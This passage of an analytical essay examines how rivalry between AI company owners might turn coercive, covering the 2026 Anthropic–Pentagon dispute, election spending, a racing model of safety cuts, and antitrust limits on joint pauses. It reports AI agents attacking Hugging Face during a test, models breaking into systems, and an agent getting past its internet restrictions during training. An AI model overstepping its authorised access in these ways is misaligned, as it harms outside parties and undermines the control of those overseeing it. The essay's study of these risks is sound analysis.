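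United Fruit paid Zemurray in shares, which gave him a stake in his old rival's success, in line with the bargaining theory in the last section. But United Fruit's share price then fell by about 90%, and early in 1933 Zemurray collected enough votes from other shareholders to take over its management. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so neither company could take over Anthropic's management this way.

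### What the violent rivals had, and whether today's owners have it

Companies that sent armed men usually wanted a place they could occupy, such as an island, a fort at a river junction, a canyon or a smelter. Data centres are also fixed in one place, but a rival would gain little by capturing one. The machines would still need electricity, a network connection and the owner's software, and police would arrive long before the intruders could train a model. Damaging a data centre would be easier than using a captured one, and might satisfy an owner who wants his rival to fail more than he wants the machines.

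The deadliest fights also took place where nobody with authority over both sides could step in quickly. A one-way voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, according to Srivastava, so a complaint and its answer took most of a year. By contrast, the same police forces and federal courts have authority over all the American owners of large platforms. An American and a Chinese developer are more like the Dutch and English companies, because no court has authority over both. Hacking also weakens the state's control, even within one country, if investigators cannot tell who did it.

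The companies that used force often had some claim to be acting within the law. The Dutch on Ambon held a trial for treason, both fur companies had magistrates among their leaders, and the American railroads had court orders. Companies seem to have found it easier to use force when two authorities contradicted each other and each side could pick one. American courts now have a clear order of appeal and federal judges who are much harder to bribe than those of 1868. The danger remains between countries, because one government may approve of an attack that the other calls a crime. A government that licensed its companies to hack foreign competitors would give them roughly the legal cover that a charter once did.

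Force was also easier to use for companies that already had suitable people nearby. The East India companies had sailors and soldiers, Selkirk could hire soldiers discharged after the Napoleonic Wars, and railroads had thousands of labourers. Today's owners have guards but no armies. The Star mentions OpenAI's partnership with the defence firm Anduril to counter enemy drones and its Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but supplying the military does not give OpenAI command of it. The owners do have almost everything they need for a cyberattack, because they employ excellent programmers and some of their models are very good at hacking.

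In the fur trade, violence grew out of one company's attempt to withhold pemmican from its rival, whose canoe crews could not replace it and would go hungry within days. Compute is the nearest equivalent now, and SpaceX could end its leases to Anthropic on 90 days' notice, but Anthropic would have other suppliers and could go to court.

These conditions make armed clashes between American owners very unlikely. Hacking is much more plausible, particularly between companies in rival countries, because the attackers have the means, police may not identify them, and no court has authority over both companies.

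### Where the comparison breaks down

Only one side at a time could hold the most valuable things in the spice and fur trades, but a thief can copy a model's weights without removing the original. The victim may not notice, and two rivals can end up with the same weights. This removes much of the reason to occupy anything. It also makes a small private raid more attractive than it was in 1816, when Selkirk could hardly have taken Fort William secretly. The closest older parallel is probably the shareholder at Krasnoyarsk who lost a fortune by being erased from the company's list of owners.

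Investors have a mixed record of preventing violence, so they may not be likelier to prevent it now than they were then. Phillips and Sharman stress that profit was the company-states' overriding goal, and the Dutch company conquered Banda because a nutmeg monopoly was profitable. Morgan, acting partly for investors, ended a fight that was losing them money. Investors therefore seem to restrain an owner when fighting is expensive, and to tolerate or encourage him when it is profitable. Selkirk was harder to restrain because he wanted a colony as well as a dividend and had enough shares to get his way. An owner today who has most of the votes and a mission beyond profit is more like Selkirk than like the Dutch company's directors in Amsterdam.

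Employees now have more power than a clerk on Ambon, who was months from home and could not join another firm if he disliked his orders. An AI researcher can resign and quickly find another job. An owner who ordered sabotage would need the silence of people who could leave, testify or start a competitor. The closest older case is the revolt of the North West Company's field partners, which helped bring about its merger with the Hudson's Bay Company. This check on owners would weaken if AI systems did the employees' work.

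The biggest change since then has been in the reach of states. In 1816 Britain had no police near the Red River, and its commissioner reached the colony a year after the battle. Phillips and Sharman explain the decline of the company-states partly by European governments' growing ability to send their own forces across the world. In a passage Colley quotes, they write that companies can no longer have "private aircraft carriers, attack submarines, armoured divisions, or fighter squadrons".

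Colley is not convinced, and suggests, as a question, that Huawei may be a kind of modern company-state, because a company with advanced enough technology could subvert the weapons of others instead of owning any. She gives no example of Huawei doing this, and the American government was able to cut Huawei off from its chips. But she is right that a company may not need weapons of its own. A state can easily see a private army being raised, whereas the ability to break into computers looks much like ordinary engineering until someone uses it.

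### How far eight cases can take the argument

Eight cases cannot show how likely today's owners are to use force. Historians write about Seven Oaks because people died there, while thousands of pairs of companies competed by cutting prices in the same decades and left little record beyond their account books. Adding three cases that ended in bargains makes the sample less lopsided, but it is still not random.

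In three of the cases (the Erie fight, the union of the English companies and Morgan's settlement), a government had firm control over both sides and nobody was killed. Even if the cases had been chosen at random, three peaceful ones in a row would occur about one time in 20 if the true chance of killing in such rivalries were 63%. Most people's confidence in courts and police rests on the enormous number of ordinary rivalries that never became violent, and these three cases add very little to it.

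The causes are also hard to separate. On Ambon, on the Red River and in Siberia, enforcement was weak, but the prize could also be occupied and armed men were nearby. The fights of 1868 and 1869 make this easier, although a single pair of cases is weak evidence. Gould and Fisk faced the same corrupt courts in both fights and turned to crowds of men only when the prize was a railway line.

The cases are more useful for ruling out general claims. The trials on Ambon and the private arrests on the Red River disprove the claim that companies never use force without a government's orders. The agreements of 1709, 1821, 1880 and 1929 disprove the claim that bitter rivals cannot settle. However, no company in the eight cases could have attacked a rival on another continent within seconds and without being identified.

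## Whether governments restrain the owners or become what they fight over

A government with the power to stop a fight between two owners can also use that power to help one of them win. In the Erie War of 1868, New York had full authority over both sides but did not restrain them, because both had paid its legislators.

A government can therefore punish coercion no matter who commits it, or one owner can capture the government and use it against another. In the earlier sabotage example, an attack that would earn $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion was profitable only if the company's chance of losing everything was below about 1%. Suppose investigators would identify the attacker one time in five. If the government always punishes an identified attacker, that chance is 20% and attacking makes no sense. If it would punish an identified attacker who is a friend of the president only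 one time in 25, the friend's chance falls to 0.8% and the attack is profitable. The friend's rivals still face a 20% chance, so they cannot safely retaliate.

A government may also want the technology for itself and quarrel with an owner even when no rival is involved. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best available case for telling these possibilities apart.

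### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and notes that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

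Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without a human in charge, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote the existing surveillance laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Anthropic is both too dangerous to use and essential.

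Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, with more than an hour left, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are defence contractors that supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its compute at once, which no single rival could have caused. They kept serving Anthropic, and in April Amazon and Google agreed to provide more computing power.

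The formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and forbade other contractors to use the company as a subcontractor on covered work, but required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that American forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

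### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March, and the two courts disagreed. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand, and exceeded its authority under the first of the two laws. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from any supplier it chose.

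On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority held that a supplier could be a risk without meaning any harm. It also found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public advocacy. The Pentagon had skipped steps that the law requires before such a decision, but the majority considered this harmless.

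According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on two incidents. In the first, Claude turned down requests from a federal agency's researchers. In the second, Anthropic objected that a possible military operation would break its terms. The first is weak evidence because, by Lin's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem.

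Trump appointed both judges in the majority, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, so party alone does not explain the split.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. This forecast has limited support because it relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in the executive's favour.

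For now, Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban, and the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though no court has confirmed this figure. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled in the quarter in which the ban began, and it raised $81.3 billion when it went public. The government hurt Anthropic but did not come close to ruining it, though the order to contractors might have ruined it if Amazon and Google had cut the company off.

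### What rivals gained, and how to read the dispute

OpenAI gained most visibly. According to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, it signed a defence contract while the government was punishing Anthropic, and claimed the same safeguards that the Pentagon had just rejected. In July OpenAI published principles that exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions from its Pentagon contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

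If OpenAI's limits are equivalent to Anthropic's, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it accepted from OpenAI. But the limits may not be equivalent, because a contract could forbid only what the law already forbids, or let the Pentagon judge what counts as surveillance. Either would give the military more freedom than Anthropic offered. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department.

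People who see the government as a referee can point out that a private company tried to limit what an elected government's armed forces may lawfully do, and the dispute then went to court. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would justify buying from another supplier, but it hardly justifies telling contractors to drop Anthropic from work unrelated to the military.

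People who see the government as a prize for rival companies point out that Anthropic lost its contracts and OpenAI gained one within days. Seventeen former national security officials warned the appeals court that its ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). But nothing on record shows that OpenAI asked the government to punish Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and so did four technology trade associations, presumably because they feared that the government could do the same to their own companies.

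The evidence fits a government acting for its own reasons better than it fits either reading. Officials wanted unrestricted use of Claude, were angry when they didn't get it, and made an example of Anthropic. But the episode also gives owners more reason to try to capture the government. The supply-chain label normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Owners now know that an administration will use it on an American developer, and that one appeals court has allowed this.

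### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives backed two opposing networks of political committees in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. The totals and results in the table come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the details of gifts to Leading the Future come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*.

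| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Company money | $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity | $20 million that Anthropic announced in February 2026 |
| Personal money | $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife; $12.5 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz in 2025 | Dario Amodei and other donors |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
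| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. By these figures, the two networks spent about $23 million on the race. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which analysed election records, put the total at $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Reported totals of over $29 million would have to include other groups. Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one, which would have given it a 65% chance of winning in the simple contest model. Its defeat is weak evidence against the model, since primary voters care about many things besides AI.

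Leading the Future's better record in November is also less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its biggest bet of the general election, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

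Voters limited what the two networks could achieve more than cost did. Together the networks spent about $117 million, little more than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. But according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress.

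Musk spent more than $445 million on the same elections, nearly four times as much as both networks combined. Most of that spending concerned issues other than AI regulation, but it still buys access. An owner spending his own fortune needs nobody's consent, whereas a company's directors have to approve its donations and its investors can object. Staff can sometimes restrain an owner's personal spending, though. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested about the Bores race.

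Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so an owner needs far fewer allies there to block regulation than to pass a law. Election money is therefore better at keeping regulation weak than at turning Congress against a particular rival. An owner who wanted the government to act against a rival would do better to seek help from the president and his officials, who blacklisted Anthropic without a vote in Congress.

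### When a government depends on an owner

Soon after Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine's army came to rely on Musk's Starlink satellites for communications, which gave him power over Ukraine. The best-known example of his using it is his refusal to extend coverage to Crimea. In July 2025 Reuters reported that he had also ordered engineers to cut existing coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, the Kherson case is more serious, because troops lose more when a service they are using stops than when they are refused a new one.

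The United States government could try to use this dependence too. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink to press Ukraine into a deal over its minerals. Musk denied the report. If he and his government had acted together, Ukraine would have had little defence, because it could not have appealed to one against the other.

A public quarrel between Trump and Musk on 5 June 2025 showed how much the American government depended on Musk. Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA uses to send astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had no other American spacecraft ready for regular crew flights, because Boeing's Starliner had run into trouble on its first flight with astronauts aboard. Musk withdrew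 the threat within hours.

Musk's angry post lasted an afternoon and is weak evidence of what he would do. The administration's subsequent review of SpaceX's contracts is more informative. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials concluded the government could not do without most of them. But SpaceX also needed the government as a customer, and the government could have tried to compel it to keep flying. Each could hurt the other badly, which may be why both stopped.

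No AI developer is yet as hard for the government to replace. The Pentagon could switch from Anthropic to OpenAI, even if some officials preferred Claude, whereas NASA had no alternative provider.

### Whether the two kinds of power are fusing

In 2021, Bremmer sketched three futures, in which companies would displace governments, governments would regain control, or the state would give way to an order led by companies. He revised that view in 2025, arguing in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that technology power and state power are instead merging. In the United States, a few owners shape public policy while running their companies. In China, companies have had to serve the Communist Party's goals since the state acted against Ant and Alibaba. He thinks the two systems are becoming alike in practice because control matters more than accountability in both.

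He argues that American owners stopped trying to escape the state because they cannot build frontier technology at scale without its support, and because rivalry with China has made that support more valuable. His main example is Musk, who spent nearly $300 million to help Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies while still running his companies.

That example soon looked like weaker evidence for the thesis. Trump and Musk quarrelled over Dragon within weeks of his essay, and a president who can threaten his largest donor's contracts is hardly under that donor's control. But by 2026 they had made up. On 30 September Hegseth set up Project Meridian, a panel on the future of warfare led by Musk, the arms manufacturer Palmer Luckey and the politician Newt Gingrich. They work under Michael, who also wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, according to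 IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* and the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

SpaceX has won more than $8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Targets Secretive Musk-Led Pentagon Panel Over 'Enormous Potential Conflicts of Interest'*. In November, three watchdog groups sued over a Pentagon panel led by Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, saying it breaks a law requiring such committees to be open and balanced. MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the project, says contributing to it gives nobody an advantage in winning contracts. On 23 November a judge ordered everyone involved to keep their records but has not decided whether the panel is legal.

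The ban on Anthropic came seven months before the panel, so the panel cannot explain it. Musk also has a reason to protect Anthropic, which provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Bremmer is right that owners and officials have grown closer, but "fusion" suggests something permanent, and the ties so far depend on a few men who have already fallen out once. Scenarios of AI-enabled coups suppose that AI could let a president or an owner do without soldiers and officials. If that ever happened, it would matter a great deal whether the president or the owner was in charge.

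### Which restraints bind

Restraints on the owners differ most in whether anyone can enforce them:

| Restraint | Force | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Federal testing under an executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | The National Security Agency tests models before release |
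| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Can compel evidence, and may lead to a binding order | An industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Binding | Information, safety tests, fines, and withdrawal from the EU market |
| California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI | Binding if the state wins | A challenge to how OpenAI tests its models |

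Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force". An overseer who answers to the president could act impartially or favour the president's friends, and the accord gives companies no way to appeal unfair treatment.

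A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed its inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. The commission can demand documents and sue over deceptive practices or unfair competition, so it could act directly if one owner coerced another. But Trump removed its two Democratic members in March 2025, and rivals may doubt that it would pursue a company he likes.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its maker to withdraw it, and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $12 billion. These rules deal with safety and transparency, while how companies treat each other is a matter for competition law.

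The European Commission is distant from the owners' influence in Washington but not free of it. In December 2025 it fined Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking the EU's rules on online platforms. Senior American officials attacked the fine, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had helped write those rules, from entering the United States. Washington described this as a defence of free speech, but it also helped all the American owners, not only Musk, against a regulator they disliked.

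### What would show that one owner had captured a government

A contract or a seat on a panel is weak evidence of capture, because governments have to buy from somebody and companies that lose usually complain. The evidence would be much stronger if an owner asked officials to act against a competitor, and they did so for something the owner's company also did, at some disadvantage to the government itself. The ban on Anthropic did disadvantage the government, because officials still wanted its Mythos model. OpenAI may also have had similar limits in its contracts, but no rival is known to have asked for the ban.

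Whether officials obeyed the courts would also matter. If the full appeals court rules for Anthropic, but the Pentagon quietly keeps contractors from using Claude while a favoured developer takes over the work, the law will no longer protect that developer's rivals. If the Pentagon complies with the ruling, Anthropic will have beaten a hostile administration without needing to capture any part of the government.

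Project Meridian may provide a clearer test. Its recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, and the court has ensured that its messages and drafts will be preserved. If they show that Musk wrote a recommendation to exclude competing AI developers, and the Pentagon adopts it without inviting other bids and against the advice of its own buyers, that would be hard to explain unless he had used the department against his rivals.

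## How rivalry between companies could lead to catastrophe

A catastrophe would be harm on the scale of a million deaths or the permanent loss of self-government. That is far worse than one owner capturing a government department, which would mean lost contracts for rivals and less choice for customers. Rivalry between companies could lead to a catastrophe in three ways. Developers could rush out a dangerous system that nobody can control. One company's AI could break into another's systems and start a fight that spreads. Or companies could build armed forces of their own. There is most evidence for the first of these and least for the third.

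### How haste could end in disaster

For haste to cause a catastrophe, four things must all happen:

1. Pressure from rivals makes a developer move faster than it otherwise would.
2. The developer saves the time by cutting tests and safeguards.
3. The system it builds can do enormous harm.
4. Nobody stops the system in time.

Rivalry has already rushed the release of one AI product, when rumours about Anthropic's chatbot led OpenAI to hurry ChatGPT out. In other industries, it has also led companies to hide their products' limitations. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, even though aviation had a regulator and decades of experience with accidents.

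*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how far rivals would cut safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

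A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so a team gains little by cutting safety when *µ* is large.

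Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team with safety *s* cuts it by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But with *n* teams, it would have won one race in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins slightly more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), and if that number is above 1, teams choose complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* = 1, every team chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

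If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins. With a lead of Δ over the second team, it chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.4. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.4 × 0.5, so the rival has no reason to cut further.

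The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk. If *µ* is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

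Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI companies, and the assumption that the first powerful AI settles everything is false if leads stay short. The model also caps enmity at 1, although an owner could in principle prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Brockman's 2018 remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies suggests an enmity well below 1.

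The model also favours merging teams, which would please nobody who fears a single winner.

### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new version of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This rule is much like that of the leader in the model, who is only as safe as its lead allows.

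The pauses that summer fit the model less well. In July, during a test, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, halted outside tests of their hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

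On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a wider pause, covering all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

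OpenAI therefore gave up time while a strong rival kept working, which is evidence against the idea that competition forces every developer to press on. But the August pause set OpenAI back only slightly, and a company willing to accept a small setback might not accept a large one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a finding by the AI evaluation organisation METR that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a developer that stops completely for two weeks falls about 8% behind in the length of task its AI can complete, while one that stops for a year falls behind by a factor of eight.

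It is also unclear how much rivalry contributed to the accidents. Rivalry may rush companies into building careless tests, but a monopoly with plenty of time could build them too.

No AI model has caused a catastrophe so far, so the third step is still a prediction. The Hugging Face attack gives some reason to worry about the fourth. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August incident report, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

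### The call to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

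Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would work with their governments' help to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

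Among his rivals, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

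In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He instead suggests a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development.

In the racing model, teams are much better off if everyone keeps to a slowdown. If the five teams that each chose a safety of 0.2 all raised it to 1, each would still win one race in five, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to zero. But each team could gain by cheating. A team that secretly cut its safety to 0.6 would win about 60% of the time instead of 20%. Even allowing for the disasters it might cause, its expected gain would rise from 0.20 to about 0.36.

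Evaluators inside each company could catch a company that cheated this way. The model's finding about information suggests that evaluators should tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, but not how capable its AI models are. If developers examined each other's models before release, as Musk earlier suggested, they would learn both. But secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other enough to reach an agreement, as Armstrong and colleagues note.

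A slowdown would also suit whoever is ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei made his proposal while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asks why the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would burden newcomers and expresses doubt that the evaluators would be independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it gets some from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

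Amodei may still be right about the danger, but this is a good reason to have someone other than the companies choose and pay the evaluators.

### How competition law bears on a joint pause

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including bare agreements between competitors to produce less. A court might see a joint pause as such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

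A court that did weigh the benefits might still reject safety as an excuse. In 1978 engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves argued before the Supreme Court that such bidding would lead to dangerous work. The court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

Felstead compares several designs for a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities:

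| Design | Legal risk | Could rivals rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low | No |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | Partly |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | High | Yes, if they can check one another |
| A law orders them all to stop | Little or none | Yes, if the government enforces it |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating help make a pause effective, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. A company that lost in court could owe three times the damage it caused, and state governments and customers can sue even if the federal government does not. Felstead (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025) thinks this risk may deter companies from even harmless cooperation, such as joint testing.

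Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October 2026 AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

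Other officials think the companies don't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held the post, said the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, also thinks existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

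The two sides are partly talking about different things. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said companies could generally share technical warnings about cyberattacks, and a warning about a dangerous flaw in an AI model is similar. But Mondaq notes this policy does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a federal law that protects some joint research also offers only partial protection.

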